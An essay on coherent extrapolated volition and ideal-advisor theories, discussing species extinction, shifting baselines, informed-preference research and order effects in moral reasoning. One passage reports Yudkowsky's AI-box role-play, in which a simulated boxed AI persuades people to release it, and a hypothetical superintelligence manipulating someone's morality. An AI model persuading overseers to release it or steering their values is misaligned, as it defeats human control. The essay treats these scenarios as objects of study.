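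Attachment is more like the love of a childhood landscape. One woman might grow up hearing wolves from her bedroom, while another with the same temperament only reads about them. The second may know more about wolves and admire them just as much, but she won't miss them. If wolves had never evolved, the first would probably have become attached to some other animal. Of the three sources of value, only attachment clearly depends on acquaintance, and learning more facts won't necessarily produce it.

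A scheme could try to supply the missing experience of a species through imagination. David Lewis's theory is based on what we would value if we imagined it as fully as possible, and a person who vividly imagined a childhood among wolves might well come to love them. She might also come to love hyenas, giant sloths or animals that never existed if someone had her imagine growing up with those. Whoever chose the animals would then partly determine what she came to love.

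This sort of dependence needn't reach a person's fundamental values. A mother would have loved a different child if she had had one, but she would have cared about her own child whichever one she had. Attachment to wolves could likewise be one result of a general tendency to love the animals one grows up with. The dependence is more worrying if a powerful AI fills every forest with wolves for ever because the people it consulted happened to grow up near them.

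Some evidence suggests that living with wolves changes what people want. Whitehead and Hare describe research in Spain by Pettersson and colleagues, who found two opposed views in places where wolves had died out. One was that people should cut back their activities so that wolves could flourish, and the other was that local farming and rural traditions should come first. Where wolves had never disappeared, many residents, including shepherds, were more pragmatic and wanted to share the burdens and benefits fairly.

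This comparison is suggestive, but wolves may have survived in those places because the people there were already pragmatic. Residents who live with wolves also know more about how to live with them. The comparison doesn't show whether the two groups would still disagree if everyone knew what the shepherds know.

### The last man

In all the cases so far, somebody is around to value the wolves. Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, considered a case where nobody is. He imagined that the last man alive after the world system collapses kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley thought the man does wrong, although he does nothing wrong according to what Routley called "basic chauvinism", the traditional view that people may use nature as they please.

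The living things are no longer useful to anyone, and nobody's attachment to them matters except perhaps the man's own, so if his act is wrong, it must be for some other reason. As Wienhues and colleagues recount, Joel Feinberg thought that we owe the protection of endangered species to future humans rather than to the species themselves. On this view, the last man has no reason to stop, since no humans will come after him. Robin Attfield used a similar case to argue that trees have morally relevant interests of their own.

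One might answer Routley that, by definition, nothing can have value without someone to value it. Routley and Routley replied in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that a definition can't settle the matter. "Value" already has an ordinary meaning that isn't restricted to humans, so anyone who restricts it by definition is making a claim that others can reject.

Defenders of value extrapolation can reply more simply that the idealised person doesn't have to live in the world she is judging. We can ask someone today whether she would want wolves to outlive humanity, just as we can ask whether she wants her grandchildren to do well after her death. If the verdict of idealised people makes moral claims true, the last man acts wrongly in killing everything as long as they would condemn him, even though none of them is there to do it. Routley's case therefore doesn't refute theories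 that connect value with valuers. A realist could still object that killing everything would be wrong even if every idealised person approved, and the case doesn't resolve that dispute.

The last man example also doesn't isolate the question of whether species matter, because the last man kills many individual animals and seems to do it out of sheer destructiveness. Lamb, in *The Last Man*, examines a variant as well as the original because it isn't obvious exactly what the example shows.

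To remove the killing from Routley's example, suppose the last man is dying and has to press one of two buttons. Both leave the same number of wild animals with equally good lives, but one leaves some wolves and the other leaves extra foxes instead. Someone who thinks the man ought to save the wolves values the species for itself. The case for the wolves seems weaker than the case against the slaughter, so the killing probably gives Routley's example some of its force.

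Suppose the last man lives in the world where wolves never evolved, and has a machine that could create them with no downside. It would be strange to call him wicked for leaving it off. Yet if all that mattered was whether wolves existed, leaving it off would be as bad as painlessly killing the last pack. Perhaps we object to destroying something that already exists. An idealised person could object to that in every world, but she would have to act on it only in a world that had wolves.

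### What fishers and villagers forget

When real species disappear, later generations often don't know what they have lost. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, describe how people without information about the past accept the conditions they grew up in as normal. As the environment gets worse, people come to accept worse conditions. This might look like moral drift, because standards change without anyone arguing for the change.

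*Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. Fish populations in the area had fallen steeply over the previous sixty years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, even though people who remembered it were still alive.

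These are mainly differences in what the fishers believed. A young man who thinks groupers were always scarce has no reason to want the old numbers back, whatever his values are. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets recognised that people had overfished a certain shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Idealisation would correct the beginners' belief, and they might then want what the older fishers want. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes a syndrome that leads people to underestimate how much the environment has changed, which is a factual mistake.

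Some of the difference between generations could remain even if both knew the same facts, though. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* distinguishes perceptions from knowledge, since people who know the same things about the environment can interpret a change differently. A young fisher might believe everything his grandfather tells him about the groupers and still think today's sea is good enough. That would be some evidence of a difference in values, but the comparisons of catches and depleted species can't detect it. We would have to give both generations the same information and then ask what they would give up to restore the fish. Experiments that inform people about species come closer to doing this.

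Official targets can shift in the same way. Whitehead and Hare discuss the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 a British conservation committee set restoration objectives for the area using data from the previous ten years, although historical records showed vast changes since the early nineteenth century. The committee chose a lower target than it might have if it had used the older records. We can explain this choice without assuming that its members cared less about fish than earlier generations did.

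Jarić and colleagues study a more complete kind of forgetting, which they call societal extinction, in which a society loses its collective memory and knowledge of a species, along with the stories and pictures that kept it familiar. In southwestern China, people gradually forgot local birds that had disappeared, until they could no longer name any of the missing species. The thylacine (a striped marsupial predator) and the Tasmanian devil disappeared from mainland Australia several thousand years ago, and Indigenous people there forgot them. In Tasmania, where both animals survived, they remained important to Indigenous people.

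The Australian case resembles the wolf example quite closely, because one population lived alongside a species that the other lacked. But it doesn't show that the two populations had different fundamental values. Both might have cared about the animals they lived among, and the mainlanders lived among fewer.

Jarić and colleagues suggest that extinction also makes some species better known. The dodo and the thylacine, for example, appear on logos and as mascots. But people may know of a species without valuing it, and their idea of it may not be much like the real animal. After Spix's macaw, a blue parrot, died out in the wild, some children in part of its former range in Brazil thought it lived in Rio de Janeiro, because they had seen it in the animated film *Rio*. An idealised version of such a child would learn that this was wrong, and might or might not stay fond of the bird.

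People can also revive an interest on purpose. The Alagoas curassow, a bird from northeastern Brazil, disappeared from the wild about forty years ago, and conservationists reintroduced it in 2019 after a publicity campaign that presented it as a fellow Alagoan. The campaign taught people where the bird came from, but it also appealed to their regional pride. Someone who came to want the bird back out of pride may have acquired an attachment rather than corrected a mistake.

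Jarić and colleagues say that many of the causal links they propose, such as the one from forgetting a species to supporting conservation less, are still largely hypotheses. The evidence best supports the claim that people lose knowledge when species disappear. Idealisation is supposed to restore that knowledge, as long as some record survives or the scheme can recover the facts in another way, but it may not restore the lost experience. Soga and Gaston list lack of experience, memory and knowledge among the causes of shifting baselines, and vivid experiences of animals tend to stay with people longer than pictures and stories do. If removing a species permanently changes anyone's values, it probably does so by preventing people from forming attachments.

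### Leaving animals out of the extrapolation

We could also leave wolves in the forest but remove them from the extrapolation by not counting their interests. CEV does this to every non-human animal, because it extrapolates only the wishes of humans. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* argues that a scheme should directly include the interests of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have experiences such as pain. His alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would cover farm animals, wild animals and any digital minds that turn out to be sentient.

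Moret starts from two schemes that almost nobody would accept, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds the AI and one that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Men who reflected under ideal conditions might care as much about women's interests as about their own, but the chance that they wouldn't is great enough that we would reject the scheme if we could include everybody instead. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to animals, whose treatment would depend on how much idealised humans happened to care about them.

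Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them. People have also caused animals enormous suffering in factory farms, largely for the taste of meat. If men had treated women that way, he argues, we would be even less willing to trust that men's extrapolated wishes would protect women.

Moret also worries that a civilisation guided by such an AI might spread suffering wild animals to other planets, or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. He thinks even a small chance of suffering on this scale would be a strong reason to include animals from the start, though he accepts that other considerations could outweigh it in practice.

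The usual reply is that idealised humans would care about animals anyway. In a version Moret attributes to Yudkowsky, if animals' interests ought to count, people who knew more and had reflected longer would want them to count, so an AI that followed those people's wishes would protect animals. Moret also cites Stuart Russell, who argues that human preferences already include the welfare of animals, and that it is hard to justify building an AI that cares about animals more than humans do.

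The reply is plausible for anyone who already loves animals and simply doesn't know how farms treat them. It is less convincing as a guarantee, because it assumes that people's attitudes to animals would converge, which moral drift could prevent. Moret's scheme would make the outcome for animals depend less on the starting point, because their interests would count even if the humans had drifted towards indifference.

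On the other hand, someone has to decide to include animals. Moret acknowledges this, arguing that designers can't leave it to the AI to decide whose interests count, and that extrapolating only humans' values already answers that question. But designers in 1800 might have answered it differently from Moret, so his proposal makes the result depend less on the circumstances of the people consulted and more on those of the people who write the rules.

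Including animals would also change how removing a species affects the result. In CEV, removing wolves could affect the result only through what humans know, want and have the resources to do. If the interests of wolves count directly, a world without them has fewer interests to consider, even if no human feels any differently. This isn't moral drift, because the change comes from whose interests are counted and not from a change in anyone's values.

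Nor would it necessarily favour bringing wolves back. Scotland's sheep and deer are sentient too, and their interests would count against bringing back animals that eat them. Faria, who thinks that only the welfare of sentient individuals matters, accepts that conservation should give way when it imposes greater harms on them. An idealised person who agreed with her might protect the wolves that already exist but not recreate any, even if doing so cost nothing.

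## Would removing information change what an idealised person would choose?

Fred asked for the wrong box only because he didn't know where the diamond was. Similarly, in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, someone asks for orange juice without knowing that the refrigerator contains only lemonade, so their friend brings lemonade. At first glance, these examples suggest that it doesn't matter what the real person failed to know, because the idealised person has full information.

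The LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, compares coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the philosophers' theories. A commenter there explained how the quick answer might work. A thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Suppose an AI has an accurate model of how he makes decisions, and can separate what he ultimately wants from what he believes. It can replace his beliefs with its own, run the model again and find that he would choose water. If everyone's wants and beliefs could be separated this neatly, removing a fact from someone's world would not change their idealised choice as long as the AI knew that fact. But the commenter expected an accurate model of a human to be very messy, and thought it would be hard to get coherent advice out of it.

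### Lemons, a lost speech and pineapple

The quick answer works well for facts that people can rediscover. In 1795 the British navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors, which prevented scurvy. It later switched to lime juice, which contained much less vitamin C, and by 1900 many doctors blamed the disease on tainted meat. Researchers identified the real cause in the twentieth century. A captain in 1800 and a polar explorer in 1900 both wanted healthy crews, and had both known about vitamin C, they would have packed the same juice. The loss of knowledge affected only the explorer's derivative values.

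Other information is gone for good. In the fourth century BC the Greek orator Alcidamas wrote a speech defending the freedom of the Messenians, whom the Spartans had enslaved. Almost all of it is lost, but a later commentator on Aristotle copied out a sentence in which Alcidamas claims that nature has made nobody a slave. We don't know how he argued for this. Many languages have also died out before anyone wrote down a word of them, and whatever their speakers knew and never told outsiders was lost too.

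As in the case of the wolves that vanish without a trace, how much information the idealised person recovers depends on the scheme. Firth's ideal observer would know the whole speech. Brandt's test depends on publicly accessible evidence, as Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, so a library fire that destroyed some of that evidence could change what it is rational to want.

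How much this matters depends on what was in the library. If Alcidamas had a good argument against slavery, other people could think of it again, just as they could rediscover the cause of scurvy. But nobody is likely to write the same poem twice. If people mostly change their fundamental values by following arguments, lost texts only delay the change, but if they change them by reading particular stories, a lost text might make a permanent difference.

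Some knowledge requires experience. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, but would love it if he tried it. He could read about its sugar and acid content and still not know how it tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes a similar point about choosing between two films. You need to know how each would affect you, and you can only know that by watching them.

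Sobel thinks a desire formed without this knowledge is, in a sense, for a false picture of the thing rather than for the thing itself. He was answering David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who bases a person's good on their desires should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Enoch argued that we charge a watch's battery because the watch then tracks the time better, but we would have no such reason if the time were simply whatever the watch showed. Sobel replied that the idealised person does have something to track, which is what each option would really be like. We can want them to get this right without assuming anything about which option is better.

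This reply also limits how much information a scheme has to restore. As Sobel points out, David Lewis requires only accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams requires only that the person has no false beliefs. If the purpose of information is to give an accurate picture of the options, the loss of Alcidamas's speech matters only if reading it would improve someone's picture. It might do so if he described what life was like for the Messenians under Spartan rule. It is less clear whether the loss of a purely moral argument would matter, because such an argument could change what people want without correcting their picture of anything.

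Once full information has to include experience, the quick answer needs three assumptions:

- The same facts would lead a given person to the same desires, however someone presented them.
- One person could take in all the facts and experiences.
- That person would still speak for the original.

Philosophers have attacked all three.

### One fact, many descriptions

Brandt wanted people to picture the relevant facts vividly. Velleman objected that we can represent the same fact in many ways, and that these can affect our desires differently. If so, a list of facts doesn't determine what someone would want after thinking about them.

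A famous experiment shows how this can happen. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. The first would certainly save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first. In that group, 78% chose the second.

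We could show each person both descriptions and explain that they are equivalent. They would then know everything about the programmes, but some would still feel drawn to the certain option under one description and to the gamble under the other. More information about the disease wouldn't help them decide which preference to give up.

The problem is worse when descriptions are selective. One accurate film about wolves might show cubs playing, and another might show a pack killing a calf. An idealised person should presumably watch both, but someone has to decide how long each film lasts and how close the camera gets.

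Sobel's discussion of ice cream suggests a reply. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might rinse their mouth between tastings, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. We can do this without knowing or caring which flavour they will prefer. The designer of a value-extrapolation scheme could likewise throw out any description that leaves people with a false impression, and present the rest in many combinations. If someone prefers the same option every time, the choice of description doesn't matter, and if they don't, we could say that neither option is better for them.

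This seems to be the best answer to Velleman. But if many moral questions turned out to be ties, the scheme would leave them unanswered, and whoever broke the ties would probably use the values of their own time.

### Lives that nobody can compare

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his examples was the first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to know what each was like. But once you had experienced one, none of the others could be a first kiss.

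Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), raised a related problem about whole lives. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, tasting liquorice ice cream leaves you with the same tastes you would have had after choosing peach. But a life of sympathetic attention to other people would give you different tastes from a life of stubborn insensitivity, and to appreciate either fully you would normally have to be a certain sort of person already. Rosati thought that an adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

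Sobel considered whether amnesia could help. The idealised person would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life isn't the same as living it. Someone who had been both a monk and a gambler might remember the monk's prayers with a gambler's impatience, and it is unclear why their judgement of the monk's life should count. Sobel also worried that the process would drive the idealised person insane. Even if it didn't, they might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, as we might think of ourselves after a severe brain injury. And since a person's outlook changes with age, there would be many idealised versions of them, who might disagree.

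crazy88 and the co-author suggested replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in their life and along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote and trade with one another. Nobody would have to live every life or forget any, and the voting would settle disagreements between the versions.

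The two authors admitted that this doesn't solve everything. No member of the parliament could compare their own life with all the others, so members might misjudge how good parts of their lives were. If most possible lives would drive the person mad, most members picked at random might be mad. The parliament might still look down on ordinary lives.

They thought that CEV could survive some of these faults more easily than a philosophical theory could. A theory that defines what is good for someone has to be right in every case, whereas CEV only has to estimate it accurately enough to help an AI produce a reasonably nice world. This is a fair reply if the idealised person is a guide to what is good. But if the idealised person's verdict makes moral claims true, there is no independent truth for the parliament to approximate.

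### Advice from a stranger

Rosati's other objection was that you might have no reason to care what your idealised self wants. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealised self needs empathy, which the woman herself may lack, to understand how much this hurts them. Feeling the friends' discomfort, the idealised self wants her to stop. The woman might not care, much as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like them to.

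Sobel answered a similar worry by arguing that something can suit us even though we don't want it now, because we would like it if we tried it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse their advice because the desires it would produce seemed alien. This is convincing when the visitor wanted a good meal all along, but less so for the blunt woman, unless she already cares about her friends' feelings and can't tell what they are. Rosati was not sure how strong her own objection was. According to Shemmer, she allowed that we could accept the adviser's authority if the adviser's point of view addressed the concerns that made us want better information in the first place.

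Railton's adviser also has to decide what to want for the actual person, and Shemmer asks how. An adviser who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self would be perverse. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

Shemmer then imagines an adviser who goes through a religious conversion while learning everything. His information makes the conversion reasonable but doesn't require it. He now wants you to convert too, and you can't see why you should. Shemmer proposes that someone you have good reason to trust must at least be able to see why the advice is justified. This would help with moral drift, because an adviser couldn't justify his advice just by saying that reflection had happened to change him. However, Shemmer thinks the best version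 of Railton's theory under such constraints no longer matches our ordinary idea of what is good for someone.

Norlin suggested a simpler repair, which is to take "full information" to mean everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. The adviser would then be recognisably the same sort of person, and wouldn't have to appreciate lives that the person herself couldn't. He thought Rosati might accept this.

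But what people can know depends partly on their upbringing. If a blunt person can't learn empathy, her adviser won't have any either. Two people who could have been alike might have different advisers because one had childhood experiences that the other missed. According to the quick answer, idealisation would cancel differences in what people happened to know. Norlin's repair makes the idealised person more plausible but keeps some of those differences.

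### What would voters want if they knew more?

Nobody can make a person fully informed, but political scientists have tried to estimate how public opinion would change if everyone knew as much about politics as the best-informed citizens do. They call the results "enlightened preferences".

Simulations of informed opinion start with a survey of people's opinions that includes a short quiz on politics. Suppose 30% of people do well on the quiz, and 70% of them support a policy, compared with 50% of everyone else. Observed support is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%. If we assume that everyone else would support the policy at the same rate as the well-informed if they knew as much, simulated informed support is 70%.

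That assumption could be badly wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 people are well informed, and 18 of those 30 are rich, compared with 14 of the other 70. If 90% of rich people and 40% of poor people support the policy, regardless of what they know about politics, support is the same 70% among the well informed and 50% among the rest. Teaching everybody about politics would leave overall support at 56%, because only wealth affects support in this example.

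Researchers therefore compare people who know different amounts but are otherwise similar, for instance in income, education, age, sex, race and religion. They also let knowledge affect different groups differently, since learning about a tax might make rich people like it less and poor people like it more. With one group characteristic, the model is

support = *a* + *bK* + *cW* + *dKW*,

where *K* is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and *W* is 1 for the rich and 0 for the poor. To simulate an informed public, researchers set *K* to 1 for everyone and leave *W* as it is. Predicted support is then *a* + *b* among the poor and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* among the rich, and the overall figure is the average, weighted by the size of each group.

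Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), compared actual votes with simulated fully informed votes in six American presidential elections. An individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the simulated informed probability by about ten percentage points on average. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

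Scott Althaus's *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) applied the method to opinions on policy. The simulated informed public was more liberal than the real one on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, but more sceptical of a large role for government. So knowledge didn't simply push people towards one party.

The simulated public may not be a good guide to what our idealised selves would want, because the quizzes mostly test general political knowledge, such as which party controls Congress or what job a politician holds. Learning this is unlikely to change anyone's mind about abortion. But people who know it may also have heard more arguments about abortion, be more curious or more trusting, or spend more time with people who hold certain views, and the surveys don't measure all of these things. If knowledge stands in for an unmeasured trait, the simulation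 shows what a population with different personalities or different friends would want. This is a statistical version of Rosati's worry, since the informed citizen might be a different sort of person. It also means we can't use the simulation to distinguish learning from moral drift.

Experiments can avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the information. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens told some Americans that crime had been falling, and some that foreign aid took up less than one cent of every dollar of federal spending. Those who heard about crime were less keen to spend more on prisons, and those who heard about foreign aid were less keen to cut it. Gilens also found that general political knowledge was a poor substitute for facts about the policy itself. These facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about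 politics, possibly because they were better at using new facts.

These changes seem to derive from changes in factual beliefs. Someone who wants to cut foreign aid because she thinks it takes up a large share of the budget can change her mind when she learns the true figure, without caring any more or less about foreigners.

But corrections don't always change opinions. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information About Immigration* (2019), by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, reported seven experiments on Americans, who tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. Accurate figures lowered the estimates but hardly affected attitudes to immigration. Hopkins and his colleagues suggested that people may exaggerate the numbers because of their attitudes, and not the other way round. The attitudes aren't necessarily fundamental values, though, since they might rest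 on other uncorrected beliefs, such as those about wages or crime.

### Telling people about endangered animals

Economists have run similar studies on wildlife to find out whether public willingness to pay is a sound basis for conservation policy. In *Information Disclosure and Endangered Species Valuation* (1986), Karl Samples, John Dixon and Marcia Gowen asked people to divide a fixed sum between several species. How people divided it depended on what the researchers told them about each species' appearance and how endangered it was. People gave more to a species that was in danger but could still recover than to one that was safe or already doomed.

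The effect of endangerment is easy to explain without a change in fundamental values. A person who wants species to survive will spend money where it makes the most difference. To do that, she needs to know which species are in trouble, so we should expect this information to affect her spending.

In *Endangerment and Likeability of Wildlife Species* (2007), Clem Tisdell, Hemanath Swarna Nantha and Clevo Wilson surveyed members of the Australian public about 24 native mammals, birds and reptiles, before and after giving them more information about the animals. Afterwards, how endangered each species was became the main influence on how people divided conservation money, ahead of how much they liked it. This is encouraging for the quick answer. Liking may depend on which animals someone happens to have met or seen in films, while everyone can learn about the risk of extinction. People who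 start with different favourites could therefore end up supporting the same species.

The effect of appearance is harder to interpret. A man who pays more after seeing a picture of a striped possum may always have wanted beautiful animals to exist and just learned that this is one. Or the picture may have made him fond of the possum, in which case a picture of another animal might have made him just as fond of that one.

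Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about an animal that nobody had mentioned. Suppose people learn about an endangered bat and then offer more money only for the bat. They have probably applied an old value to a new fact. If they also offer more for an obscure frog they have learned nothing about, the information may have made them care more about wild animals in general. But they could still be applying an old value, for instance if the lesson about bats taught them that extinction is more common than they had thought. So the researchers would have to give everyone the facts about extinction first. They would also have to let people choose how much to spend in total. When people divide a fixed sum, any extra money for the bat has to come from another species, so the experiment can't show whether they care more about animals overall.

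Stabell argues that preferences for the existence of species should count in decisions such as whether to allow deep-sea mining, but that they should be of high quality. By this he means, among other things, that they are well informed, not simply adapted to poor circumstances, and not in conflict with widely accepted moral standards. A good information campaign could help people become well informed. But widely accepted moral standards vary from one century to another, so two equally well-informed publics in different centuries could apply the same criteria and count different preferences.

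## Does it matter in what order and surroundings an idealised person reflects?

Suppose identical twins read the same forty books about how people should treat animals, but one starts with a philosopher who defends animals and the other with the memoirs of a contented pig farmer. They finish with the same information. If they still disagree, more facts about animals may not help, because the cause could be the order in which they read the books.

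A value-extrapolation scheme has to choose a route for the idealised person, or else show that the choice doesn't matter.

### Marcello's objection

In 2008, while Yudkowsky was publishing a series of posts about the nature of morality, a commenter called Marcello pointed out that extrapolation might not lead to a single answer. The order in which you hear arguments, or your mood when you hear them, could affect which ones you come to trust. Those arguments then affect how you judge later ones, so a small difference at the start could become a large one. *Topics to discuss CEV*, an outline for a longer text on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), includes a similar worry that the same person in two emotional states might want such different things that we could think of them as two people.

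Yudkowsky replied that an AI of this kind should act only where coherence exists. This is a reasonable answer if Marcello's effect is limited. Extrapolated people might disagree about many details and still agree that torture is bad. Similarly, the weather is so sensitive to small differences that nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but everyone can predict that July will be warmer than January.

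Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, asked why we should expect any coherence at all. He wondered how many of all possible computations give the same final answer whatever order their inputs arrive in. Adding up a shopping bill does, but most computations don't, and he saw no reason to assume that human morality is one of the exceptions. The comparison with all possible computations is a bit unfair, since human reasoning isn't a random program and people often revisit earlier conclusions. But people designed bookkeeping to be independent of order, and nobody designed moral reasoning that way.

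Wei Dai also imagined a hostile superintelligence that looks for an argument to convert you to some morality and make you ignore all later arguments against it. If it could do this to you, and convert someone else to a different morality in the same way, then whoever speaks first can decide where a person's reflection ends. A little evidence suggests that people are easier to persuade than they expect. In role-play experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked two people into letting it out, though both had been sure they would refuse. He kept the conversations private, so we can't tell whether he gave them good reasons or wore them down.

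Wei Dai argued that if there might be no coherence, the designers need a plan for an AI that stops without producing any output. In a related discussion, one commenter thought that "nothing" could not be the right result of extrapolating someone's wishes, because it would be worse than following the wishes they already have. Another replied that if the AI shuts down, people can carry on as before with their own unextrapolated minds. That would make shutting down a safe failure, as long as people don't urgently need the AI's help.

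A critic in a later LessWrong thread collected many objections of this sort and concluded that there may be hardly any coherence to find. Another member jokingly invited him to send over all the money in his bank account, since he apparently had no coherent preferences about it. The critic replied that only his present, unreflective self wanted to keep the money. He was right that having preferences now doesn't show that they would survive every kind of reflection. Still, the other member had a point, because extrapolation begins with someone who already prefers some things to others.

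In the comments on his post *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky accepted that hearing things in different orders might send us into "distinct attractors", end states that pull in anyone who gets close enough. He added that choosing which imaginary course of reflection to consult is a moral judgement, which other people can challenge. A commenter replied that he would then need a way to tell approved orders of arguments from unapproved ones. Yudkowsky thought we needn't worry much about this when one human tells another a true fact. He was more worried about a superintelligence that can search through huge numbers of argument sequences, and his main idea was to have it look for conclusions the sequences have in common.

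The philosopher Toby Ord raised a further problem in the same discussion. Suppose your present self approves of the person you will be in ten years, and that person approves of the person you will be in twenty, but your present self doesn't approve of the person you will be in twenty. Have two good changes added up to a bad one? Yudkowsky answered that this is progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. He may be right about the Greeks, but a gradual corruption could follow the same pattern, with each step acceptable to the person taking it, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the change is progress or corruption.

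### Two arguments in two orders

We can show how order might matter with a simple model. Let a number from 0 to 1 represent how much someone thinks animals' interests count, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as humans' interests. The person starts at 0.6 and will hear two arguments.

Argument A is that anyone who takes animal pain seriously should, to be consistent, go much further. It moves the person halfway to 1, but only if they are at 0.5 or more, because people below that reject its premise. Argument B is that concern for animals leads to absurd conclusions, such as a duty to stop lions from hunting. It moves the person halfway to 0, but only if they are at 0.6 or less, because more committed people accept the conclusions.

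If the person hears A first, they move from 0.6 to 0.8 and are then too committed for B to affect them. If they hear B first, they move to 0.3 and are then too sceptical for A to affect them.

Repeating the arguments widens the gap. After *n* rounds, the person who heard A first is at 1 − 0.4/2ⁿ and the person who heard B first is at 0.6/2ⁿ. After hearing both arguments five times, they are at about 0.99 and 0.02, and each finds one of the arguments completely unconvincing.

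Mood can have the same effect as order. Suppose a good lunch makes the person slightly fonder of animals, so that they start at 0.61. B now fails even if they hear it first, and A moves them to about 0.8. Without the lunch, hearing B first would have left them at 0.3.

Suppose instead that the person remembers everything and waits until the end to decide. They treat A as a vote for 1 and B as a vote for 0, and average these with their starting view. The result is (0.6 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.53, whichever argument they heard first.

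| Starting view | A, then B | B, then A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

In the step-by-step version, order matters only for people who start between 0.5 and 0.6. The starting point matters a great deal, though, since someone who starts at 0.4 ends at 0.2 and someone who starts at 0.7 ends at 0.85. With averaging, order doesn't matter for anyone, and people with different starting points get closer together. Two people who start at 0.2 and 0.6 are 0.13 apart after two arguments and would be only 0.004 apart after 99.

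The step-by-step rule assumes that the person judges each argument by the view they hold when they hear it, doesn't keep track of their starting view, and never asks whether they would have found B convincing if they had heard it earlier. The averaging rule assumes that an argument has a fixed weight whatever the listener already thinks, and that the starting view counts as much as one argument.

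The average also depends on how someone counts the arguments. If an animal advocate splits A into two arguments, the average rises to 0.65, and with ten versions of A it rises to 0.88. Averaging is also not always sensible, because some arguments are about other arguments. If B had shown that A contained a fallacy, the person should have dropped A.

An ideal reasoner would presumably do better than either rule by reconsidering old arguments and giving each the weight it deserves. But they need a standard for judging that weight, and if the standard comes from their current view, the order in which they heard the arguments can still affect the result.

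### Philosophers and runaway trains

Experiments on moral judgement have found order effects in real people, including professional philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested for these effects in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Their sample included more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 academics from other fields and about 1,400 people who weren't academics.

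Some of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's examples were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In some versions, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In others, you can stop it only by using someone's body, for example by pushing him into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just thought about pushing someone. The researchers also varied the order of cases about harmful actions and omissions, and of cases about moral luck, where two people behave equally badly but only one happens to cause harm.

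The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other two groups. The order of the cases also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Philosophers have argued about this doctrine for centuries, so we might expect trained philosophers to have settled views on it.

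In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested about 500 philosophers and about 900 other academics on trolley cases and a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Order and framing effects were no smaller among people who were made to wait before answering and encouraged to think about different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. Nor were they smaller among people who said they already knew the problems, had a stable opinion about them, or were experts on them.

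Later work is slightly more favourable to experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but the ethicists sometimes did slightly better than laypeople. The study tested expertise more broadly than the earlier experiments and did not repeat them exactly.

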